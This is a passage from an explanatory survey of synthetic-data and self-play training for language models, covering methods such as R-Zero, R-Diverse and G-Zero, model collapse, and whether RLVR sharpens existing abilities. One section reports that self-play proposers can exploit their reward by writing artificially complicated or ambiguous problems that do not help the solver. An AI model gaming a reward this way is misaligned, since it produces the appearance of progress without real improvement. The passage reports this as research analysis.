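| SBP, smaller experiment | 10 billion | 75 billion | 7.5 |
| SBP, larger experiment | 50 billion | 125 billion | 2.5 |

The lecture experiment in Yang's thesis produced a smaller gain, from 48.3% to 53.9%. SBP's ratios are lower partly because its starting collections are thousands of times larger and already repeat many facts.

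If an 8-billion-weight model had written EntiGraph's 455 million synthetic tokens and then trained on them twice, it would have needed roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁹ multiply-and-add operations. That is about 800 times as many as training once on the original articles, and five times as many as the 1,000-problem practice run in the first section's worked example. This estimate leaves out the general web text and the work of reading each article before writing about it. EntiGraph raised the number of correct answers on the test by about 770, or one for every 590,000 synthetic tokens.

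Looking facts up takes far less computing than training if the model needs them only occasionally. The computing in the example above would be enough for the model to read a 5,000-token article about 640,000 times. Yang, Band and colleagues also tested the Llama model without EntiGraph training, using a search system that put relevant extracts in its prompt. It scored 60.4%, compared with 56.2% after EntiGraph training alone. Training makes more sense when a model will use the same documents constantly. It can also supplement search, since the EntiGraph model scored 62.6% with the search system.

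Models may be able to learn new facts with less synthetic text. *KItCAT* (September 2026) replaces random tokens in the text the model reads but still trains it to predict the original next token, so each pass looks slightly different without requiring new text. On a dataset about companies, this worked better than ordinary training on paraphrases amounting to nine times the original text. That is far less than the 350 times EntiGraph used, so the comparison doesn't show that altering tokens can replace a full EntiGraph corpus. KItCAT also improved training on EntiGraph text, so the two can be combined. *DKL* (September 2026) trained only on the documents and beat two methods that depend on synthetic questions. Better planning may also reduce the amount of text needed, since *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) found that spreading synthetic text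 more carefully across topics improves results.

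## Models that write their own tasks, and why gains stop after a few rounds

The idea that a program can supply its own practice comes from board games. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which began with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go and learned by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore how the game might continue, and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's chosen moves and the game's result. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, within about four hours on thousands of specialised chips. Its full training run took about 44 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

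AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was, which kept the practice at a useful level. The rules of the game also determined who won, so every result was marked correctly. A language model practising mathematics has neither advantage. It needs a source of suitably difficult problems and a way to mark its answers.

### How a proposer and a solver train each other

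*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both write tasks and solve them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program to confirm that it works and to get the correct output. As solver, the model sees two of the three pieces (program, input and output) and has to work out the third, and the interpreter checks its answer. For example, given a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the input [3, 1, 3], it should answer [1, 3]. In other tasks it has to find an input that produces a given output, or write the program itself.

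The solver attempts each task several times, and the share of successes, r, determines the proposer's reward:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. The proposer also sees some of its earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different.

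Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, extended the approach to questions that no program can mark. They start with two copies of the same model. While the solver stays fixed, the proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one several times. Then the proposer stays fixed and writes a new set of questions. The solver trains with GRPO on those where its answers partly agree, using its own most common answer as the answer key. The proposer's reward is:

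reward = 1 − 2 × |s − ½| − λ × (similar questions in the batch / all questions in the batch)

Here s is the share of answers that match the most common one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for repetition. If ten attempts at a question produce the answer 12 five times, 14 three times and 9 twice, s is 0.5 and the reward before the penalty is 1.

| Share of attempts that succeed (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward before the penalty |
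|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

### Gains in the first rounds

Absolute Zero used only coding tasks for practice, but it raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.9 points and the score of its programming version by 15.2. Other teams' models, trained on programming problems collected by people, gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Larger models gained more. The programming versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across programming and mathematics combined.

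"Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since the models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of human text. The earlier experiments with random marks, which also used Qwen models, suggest that some of the gain may depend little on the content of the tasks.

R-Zero's gains carry over to other subjects. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had improved by 3.8 points on tests of general reasoning. More rounds can undo the progress. In *R-Diverse* (February 2026), Li, He and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds and compared it with their modified version. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

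| Model and method | Before training | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse | 42.6% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 49.2% | 54.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse | 49.2% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

The smaller model trained with R-Zero lost nearly all its gains within two rounds after its peak. Each round is short, with 5 training steps for the proposer and 15 for the solver.

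In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau when the proposer and solver could search Wikipedia. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights answered 30.4% of questions correctly after one round, 31.9% after two and 32.6% after three. The 7-billion-weight version scored 36.6%, 37.2% and then 36.0%. Without training, the same models had scored 27.0% and 30.4% when a search system put relevant text in their prompts, so most of the improvement over those scores came in the first round. The larger model also had mismatched token records between search steps more often, a technical fault that may explain part of its drop.

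Solver attempts take up most of the compute used to train a proposer. In the GRPO setup that Yue and colleagues compared with their own, the proposer writes four questions from each starting prompt and the solver attempts each four times, for a total of 20 rollouts. In their method, the proposer writes one question and the solver attempts it five times, for a total of six. The method then compares the question's reward with those of other questions that need the same number of search steps. The saving comes from writing fewer questions, since each question takes five rollouts in the GRPO setup and six in theirs.

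### Wrong votes, exploited rewards and disguised repeats

Suppose the right answer to a question is 14, but a model answers 12 in half of its attempts and 14 in 40% of them. A majority vote will usually mark 12 as correct, so GRPO makes 12 more likely and 14 less likely, and the model's answers become more consistent but less accurate. R-Zero's reward increases this risk because it is highest for questions on which only about half the answers agree, where a majority vote is less reliable than when nearly all the answers agree.

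*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which mainly proposes research directions, lists this among the main dangers of self-play. It also reports a small experiment with a related method, in which the model trains on labels it supplies itself. By the third round, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had risen from 37.1% to 40.3% on mathematics tests, and the 7-billion-weight version from 45.3% to 50.6%. Further rounds added little or lowered the score. Yu, Mou and colleagues suspect that errors in the labels had built up, but they did not measure how many labels were wrong. The pattern fits the survey by Chen and colleagues, who conclude that self-training works when the answers can be checked and deteriorates otherwise.

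A proposer can also earn its reward without writing useful problems. A solver may succeed half the time because a question requires a new idea, or because it contains a long and pointless calculation. With majority voting, an ambiguous question would earn the same reward, since the solver might interpret it one way in half its attempts and another way in the rest.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that long runs stop improving because the proposer starts writing problems that don't help the solver. They trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step, so grading errors didn't cause the stall. Over time, the proposer drifted toward artificially complicated statements. To prevent this, they have the same model also act as a guide, which scores each new problem on how natural it is and how relevant it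 is to a set of target problems the solver hasn't yet solved.

With the guide, the model passed the estimated ceiling of Bailey and colleagues' best ordinary reinforcement learning run in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, this 7-billion-weight model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-weight model solved in four attempts at each. The small model had many more attempts, because its total counts problems solved in any round. Even so, the result shows that self-play can keep improving a model beyond three rounds when a sound checker marks the work and the target problems come from outside the loop.

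Repetition also causes decline, and R-Zero's penalty for it misses two common forms. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits counts as new when it is rewritten about cars and their wheels, even though the solver needs the same pair of equations.

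Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each new question was equivalent to one of the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of repeats grew from 71% to 84% over the run. R-Diverse translates every question into a short program without the story, compares the programs, and keeps a memory of all earlier questions. Its share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory lowered the smaller model's final score by 3.0 points, and removing the program comparison lowered it by 2.1.

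### Learnable information gain

In September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, proposed a single measure of whether a loop still has something to learn from. After each round, they fine-tune a very small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly the small model predicts the next round's text. For a text x, the cost is the average over its tokens:

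ℓ(x) = average of −ln P(token)

The learnable information gain of round t is the average cost of its data minus the average cost of the previous round's data, both under the small model trained on the previous round:

Cₜ = average ℓ over round t − average ℓ over round t − 1

If the small model typically gives each token of the old data a probability of 50% and each token of the new data 40%, its losses per token are 0.69 and 0.92, so the gain, Cₜ, is about 0.22. If the new data looks like the old, the gain is zero. When the small model fits the previous round perfectly, Cₜ equals the KL divergence between the two rounds' data plus the change in their entropy, a measure of variety.

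Despite its name, the quantity measures how unfamiliar the data is, whether or not it is useful. A round of gibberish would score very high, so a score of zero is more convincing as a warning than a high score is as evidence of learning.

Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds each, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The methods included STaR, SPIN (an earlier form of self-play), and a plain loop with no special data selection.

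| Method | Best round | Score in best round | Score in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| STaR | 9 | 45.4% | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% |

All six improved, levelled off and then declined. R-Diverse was still improving when Li and colleagues stopped after five rounds, but here it also peaked. R-Zero peaked in round 9 instead of round 3, possibly because the amount of training per round differed between the two papers. The plain loop declined the most even though its answer key contained the true answers, so wrong majority votes can't be the only cause of the decline.

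The exact scores in these curves are less reliable than their rise and fall. Wang and colleagues elsewhere give the untrained model a score of 68.0% on MATH, far above the plain loop's best score of 43.0% on MATH problems. But they found the same rise and fall in Llama-3.1-8B, which peaked in round 5, and in a programming run with Qwen3-4B, which peaked in round 6.

In every run, Cₜ fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the score peaked. Stopping once Cₜ had stayed below that level for two rounds gave an average score of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Using accuracy on a separate set of problems to decide when to stop gave 47.0%, but this requires problems with known answers.

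Wang and colleagues claim that training beyond this point amounts to self-distillation on the model's most confident outputs. The model samples its training data at a temperature of 0.7 and discards unlikely tokens, so its common solutions appear in the data more often than they would under its unadjusted probabilities. Each update then makes those solutions more common still. In the plain loop, the average number of different correct solutions found in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4 between rounds 4 and 15, as this account predicts. The mathematical argument for the claim is approximate and covers supervised fine-tuning, whereas the main experiments used GRPO.

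They also put into mathematical form the point that a closed loop can't add information the model lacks. If X is the ability the model is meant to acquire, and neither the generated data nor the training method draws on anything outside the model, then:

I(new weights; X) ≤ I(old weights; X)

I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. The inequality holds in the early rounds too, when scores are still rising, so it doesn't rule out improvement.

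### Model collapse

The loss of variety in these runs resembles model collapse, which researchers first studied in models trained on the output of earlier models. For example, suppose a collection of 100 sentences contains 90 about dogs, 9 about cats and 1 about otters, and a model learns these frequencies exactly. It writes 100 new sentences, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions otters is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives otters a probability of zero, and so does every later model trained the same way.

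If otters survive the first round, they face the same risk in the next. The chance that they have disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Cats last longer, but they will eventually disappear by chance too, leaving a model that writes only about dogs. Although no single step favors dogs, the rare cases vanish because a finite sample sometimes misses them and nothing replaces them. They vanish faster when the sampling settings also discard unlikely outputs.

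In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models collapse when trained on recursively generated data, and Alemohammad and colleagues described a similar decline in what they called self-consuming models. But that same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that trainers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it, and Bertrand and colleagues found that mixing in real data can keep repeated training stable. In the example, if every model trains on the original 100 sentences plus 100 new ones, at least one of its 200 training sentences is about otters.

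Outside or older material also helped in later self-play experiments. Wang and colleagues stopped one run when the information gain ran out, then continued training on questions from public mathematics collections, with the model still writing its own answers. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. R-Diverse takes about 30% of the solver's training data from earlier rounds, and its score was 1.4 points lower without this reuse.

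Checking outputs keeps errors out of the training data, but it can't restore a correct solution that the model no longer writes. That may be why the plain loop's range of solutions narrowed even though it had the right answers.

### What makes improvement last longer

A few human examples can help a good deal. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the proposer zero to five human examples each time it writes a question. The method, R-Few, draws these examples from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. The solver trains on both human and synthetic questions, but only those it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time.

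In *SPICE* (2025), the outside material is a large collection of web documents. The proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in it, and the solver answers without seeing the document. Because the document supplies the correct answer, the method doesn't need a majority vote. The reward is again highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The table gives averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

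| Method | Outside material during training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE | Web documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

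The first 2,300 examples added 1.7 points to R-Zero's score for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. Using five times as many examples added another 0.8 and 1.6 points, respectively. With the larger model, R-Few scored higher than General-Reasoner, which trained on the full set, but that lead comes entirely from one small competition test. Yu, Liang and colleagues took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper instead of running those methods themselves, so differences of a point or so between these two methods and the others mean little.

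Human examples probably help partly by widening the range of requests that models write. Yu, Mou and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds there were. Without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, contained the equivalent of 12 kinds. When the prompts drew on a pool of 175 human-written tasks, the number rose to 29, more than the 20 in the pool. The researchers measured only variety and didn't train a model on the requests.

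Self-play is harder to extend to tasks such as giving advice or writing stories, where there is no right answer to vote on or check. A model can act as judge instead, but such judges are easy to mislead. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine of them on 150 pairs of responses in which length, formatting or tone could make the worse response look better. Without a scoring guide, the judges chose the better response between 36% and 54% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. With a guide, they chose correctly between 64% and 84% of the time.

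Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid using a judge. The proposer writes a request together with a hint for answering it. The solver first answers without the hint, and the software then measures how much less likely the hint would have made each token of that answer:

δ = average over tokens of [ln P(token | request) − ln P(token | request, hint)]

A token whose probability falls from 50% to 40% contributes 0.22 to δ. If the hint contains only information the model already had, the probabilities hardly change and δ is near zero. The proposer gets a higher reward for a larger δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The solver then answers again with the hint. Training makes this new answer more likely, and the original answer less likely, when no hint is present. Only pairs from the lower half of the δ values are used for training, partly because a very large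 δ can mean that the hint revealed the answer.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero, round 1 | G-Zero, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.0% | 32.6% | 35.0% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.8% | 40.9% | 43.1% | 43.9% |

These averages cover conversation, following instructions and competition mathematics. R-Zero lowered both averages, mostly by making the models worse at following instructions, though it raised the Qwen model's mathematics scores more than G-Zero did. G-Zero's gains are small, and four of the seven scores in the average are variants of one instruction-following test. G-Zero's first round with the Qwen model used only 730 pairs of answers, and the first 100 produced more than 40% of the gain in mathematics.

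G-Zero never checks whether the hinted answer is better. A misleading hint could also produce a large δ, and the solver would then learn from a worse answer. Two rounds are too few to tell whether such errors build up, since R-Zero was still improving at that stage.

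## Whether self-training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A closed loop adds no information to a model, yet the scores in the last section rose for several rounds before they fell. This is possible because having information is different from being able to use it. The rules of sudoku and the starting numbers determine the solution, but a person may still need twenty minutes to find it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-training makes it easier to extract knowledge the model already has.

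A language model can be able to produce an answer that it rarely gives. Suppose its answer starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, the model always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Software that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A and misses the answer that is twice as likely as the one it produces. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most likely of all possible answers can take an impractical amount of computing.

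### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain by judging its own answers. The model f answers a problem x many times and gives each answer y a score û. A weight function w turns the scores into weights, which change how often each answer counts:

f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(û(x, y))

gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

J is the average true score, such as the share of answers that are correct. In the simplest version, w is 1 for answers the model accepts and 0 for those it rejects.

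Suppose a model writes ten answers, four of them right, and accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 40% of all the answers to 60% of the accepted ones, a gap of 20 points. If the model had accepted half the right answers and half the wrong ones, the share would have stayed at 40% and the gap would have been zero. An imperfect judge can therefore raise the share of right answers, as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

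The relative gap divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement. In the example, the model could have gained 60 points, so the relative gap is one-third. Dividing this way makes models of different strengths easier to compare, since a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point.

Song and colleagues had models from several families answer each problem 128 times. In mathematics, the relative gap grew with the computing used for pretraining, provided the model reasoned before scoring each answer. The smallest models mostly had no gap, but Qwen2 with half a billion weights gained 3.4 points when it scored answers by the probability it gave to the label "Correct", and under one point when it reasoned first. The gap was wider when a stronger model did the judging. It shrank when the answers being judged came from a stronger model, because that model's mistakes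 were harder to spot.

The gap also depended on the task. The table shows results for larger Qwen2 models on trivia questions and 4×4 sudoku puzzles.

| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

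On trivia, a model that doesn't know the answer has little to check its guess against. On sudoku, only the largest models checked well enough to benefit, which is more surprising because checking a finished grid should be much easier than filling it in. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many worked checks of mathematics in pretraining but few of sudoku, so the smaller ones would have to reason out how to check a grid.

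When Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, whether the model had 7 billion weights or 72 billion. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. This resembles the self-play plateaus, and one likely cause is that the models rejected unusual but correct answers.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

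Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap between recognising facts and recalling them. They fine-tuned eight models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten paraphrases of each of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, their recall of the invented facts collapsed, while their recognition declined more slowly.

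The difference from the trivia result probably comes from who proposes the answers. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested models on answers supplied from outside, as when a user asks whether something is true. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model already rates its own mistakes as plausible. Self-training also requires a model to judge its own answers, so a model may recognise a fact when someone else states it but still be unable to use it to correct itself.

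Davidson and colleagues also changed the answers to some factual questions and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model that filters its own study notes could therefore keep outdated claims.

### The sharpening account

Sharpening means shifting a model's probability toward the answers it already scores highest. In the simplest case that Huang and colleagues analyse, an answer's score is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. For each prompt, the model generates N answers, the trainer keeps the most probable one, and fine-tuning makes that answer more likely. Once a single answer has more than half the probability, choosing the most likely token at each step always produces it.

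The number of samples this takes depends on how often the starting model produces its own top answer, y*. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / P(y* | x)

If the top answer has a probability of 10% on every prompt, C is 10, and if the probability is 0.1%, C is 1,000. Rare answers dominate the average, so if half the prompts have a top answer with a probability of 50% and the other half have one at 0.1%, C is still 501.

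Their main result is that the total number of sampled answers needed grows roughly as:

m ∝ C × log |Π| / ε²

Here ε is the share of prompts on which sharpening may fail, and |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed, and making the top answers ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities can do much better with a fixed number of samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C, but the proof requires extra assumptions about the model's structure.

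The proof shows that the model will learn to give its most probable answer, so sharpening improves accuracy only if probable answers tend to be correct. The proof assumes that the model can represent the improved behavior and that the starting model gives its best answers a reasonable probability.

The experiments suggest that these assumptions hold on some tasks. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem and fine-tuned Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable ones. This produced a relative gain in accuracy of 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K, compared with picking the most likely token at each step. In a related test without fine-tuning, choosing among more answers sometimes made GPT-3.5 less accurate, because shorter answers tend to be more probable and leave less room for reasoning.

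### How close a model gets without true answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) compared self-judged training with training on true answers. The study used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight making a false statement, which is impossible. Bob is therefore a knave, so Ann's statement is true and she is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

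The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. A model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. Training then made solutions it had consistently accepted more likely than those it had consistently rejected. In a second method, the model criticized and revised its wrong solutions. Training favored a revision over the previous attempt if the model judged that the revision had fixed the mistake. The table gives average test accuracy after one round, with the best acceptance threshold for each model.

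| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Self-revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Through self-revision, the 12-billion-weight model achieved 87% of the possible gain, the 4-billion-weight model 72%, the Qwen model 16% and the smallest model none. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles for its judgments to be useful. This is a rough guess because they tested no model with a starting accuracy between 17% and 31%, and the Qwen model gained two points despite starting below 30%.

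The models' judgments help explain the difference. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the smallest Gemma model accepted 16 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so its judgments were almost useless. The 4-billion-weight model was only slightly better, accepting 26 right and 21 wrong, but after one round of training it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong. Better judgment allowed later rounds to improve the model further, although the extra gains were small. Three rounds of self-judging brought this model to 44.1%, and moving from easier to harder puzzles brought it to 44.8%. The same sequence of puzzles with true answers brought it to 53.3%.

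Self-judging can still reduce the need for true answers. One round of self-judging followed by one round with true answers reached 53.2%, compared with 46.6% for one round with true answers alone.

Over three rounds of self-judging, the model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 hardly changed, going from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, as the sharpening account predicts. Its MATH500 score rose by only 1.6 points when it trained on ordinary mathematics problems, many of which had no single checkable answer.

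### Whether RLVR goes beyond the starting model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets outside information from the marks given to the model's answers, but it could still work mostly by sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing trained models with their starting models at high values of k. They covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

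The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the starting models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight starting model scored about nine points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

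An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 72%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 80%.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting models were just guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. In programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests, the curves crossed in the same way. The starting model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its starting model at every k they tested.

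#### Longer training

One reply was that the training runs had been too short and the tasks too familiar. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and argued that this expanded what it could solve. To keep the model's attempts varied, they added several measures to GRPO, such as penalising drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically replacing that copy with a newer one.

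Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested the ProRL models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts may well miss it on a retest. But chance alone would not easily produce almost four times as many losses as gains.

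The results varied widely by task:

- **Graph coloring:** on a hard version of this puzzle, ProRL raised the share of questions solved in one attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved everything.
- **Counting animals' legs:** ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.
- **Three other puzzle types:** ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried.

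The last group is the best evidence that long training can add abilities. It also fits the ProRL argument about familiar tasks, since 39 of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics, the subject the starting model had already practiced most.

#### Gains hidden by losses

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) argued that pass@256 can fall even when a model has made real gains. In RLVR, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 much, but it can still make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems.

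Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the average share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

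Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. GRPO would learn nothing from these. Their version instead gives each wrong attempt a mark of −1, which makes it less likely and leaves more probability for other approaches. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder tests. A refined version, which also trains a little on problems with few successes, gave these results:

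| Test | Starting model, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 | Refined version, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. On the two other tests in the paper, the refined model matched the starting model or beat it by 0.2 points. The method clearly prevents most of the losses, but the evidence that it adds many new abilities is weaker.

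Two later papers support the view that standard RLVR mostly sharpens existing abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) traces the shrinkage to problems the starting model rarely solves, and recommends keeping the model close to its original behavior on those. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that training changes the model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Sharpening would also explain how training on one problem, or even with random marks, could raise scores so much.

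#### What pass@k can and cannot show

Any boundary that pass@k reveals depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The useful test is whether the starting model could find the answer in a realistic number of attempts.

Failing all 256 attempts at a problem doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability to solve it. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 256 about 8% of the time.

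The distinction between reliability and new ability becomes less clear for long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but in practice the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

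### Combining known skills

Several groups have tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used made-up functions that change strings of letters, so the combinations could not have appeared in pretraining. For example, if g moves each letter one place along the alphabet and f reverses the string, then g("cat") is "dbu" and f(g("cat")) is "ubd". *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses the same 24 functions, likewise finds that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improves performance on combinations of different depths.

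*Select and Improve* (June 2026) reported a different result with chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model was first given worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the training brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

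The difference may depend on how often the model succeeds at the start. In November 2026, *Compositional Self-Improvement* tested chains of four string functions on 512 new problems. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% after 80 million tokens. After supervised training on combinations, accuracy started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50% within 40 million tokens. With an easier set of functions, accuracy rose from 48% to 61%. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would complete a four-step chain in 0.8% of attempts, so about 94% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success to learn from.

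*Composition-RL* (February 2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. It then tested the models on chains of three problems.

| Weights | Trained on single problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
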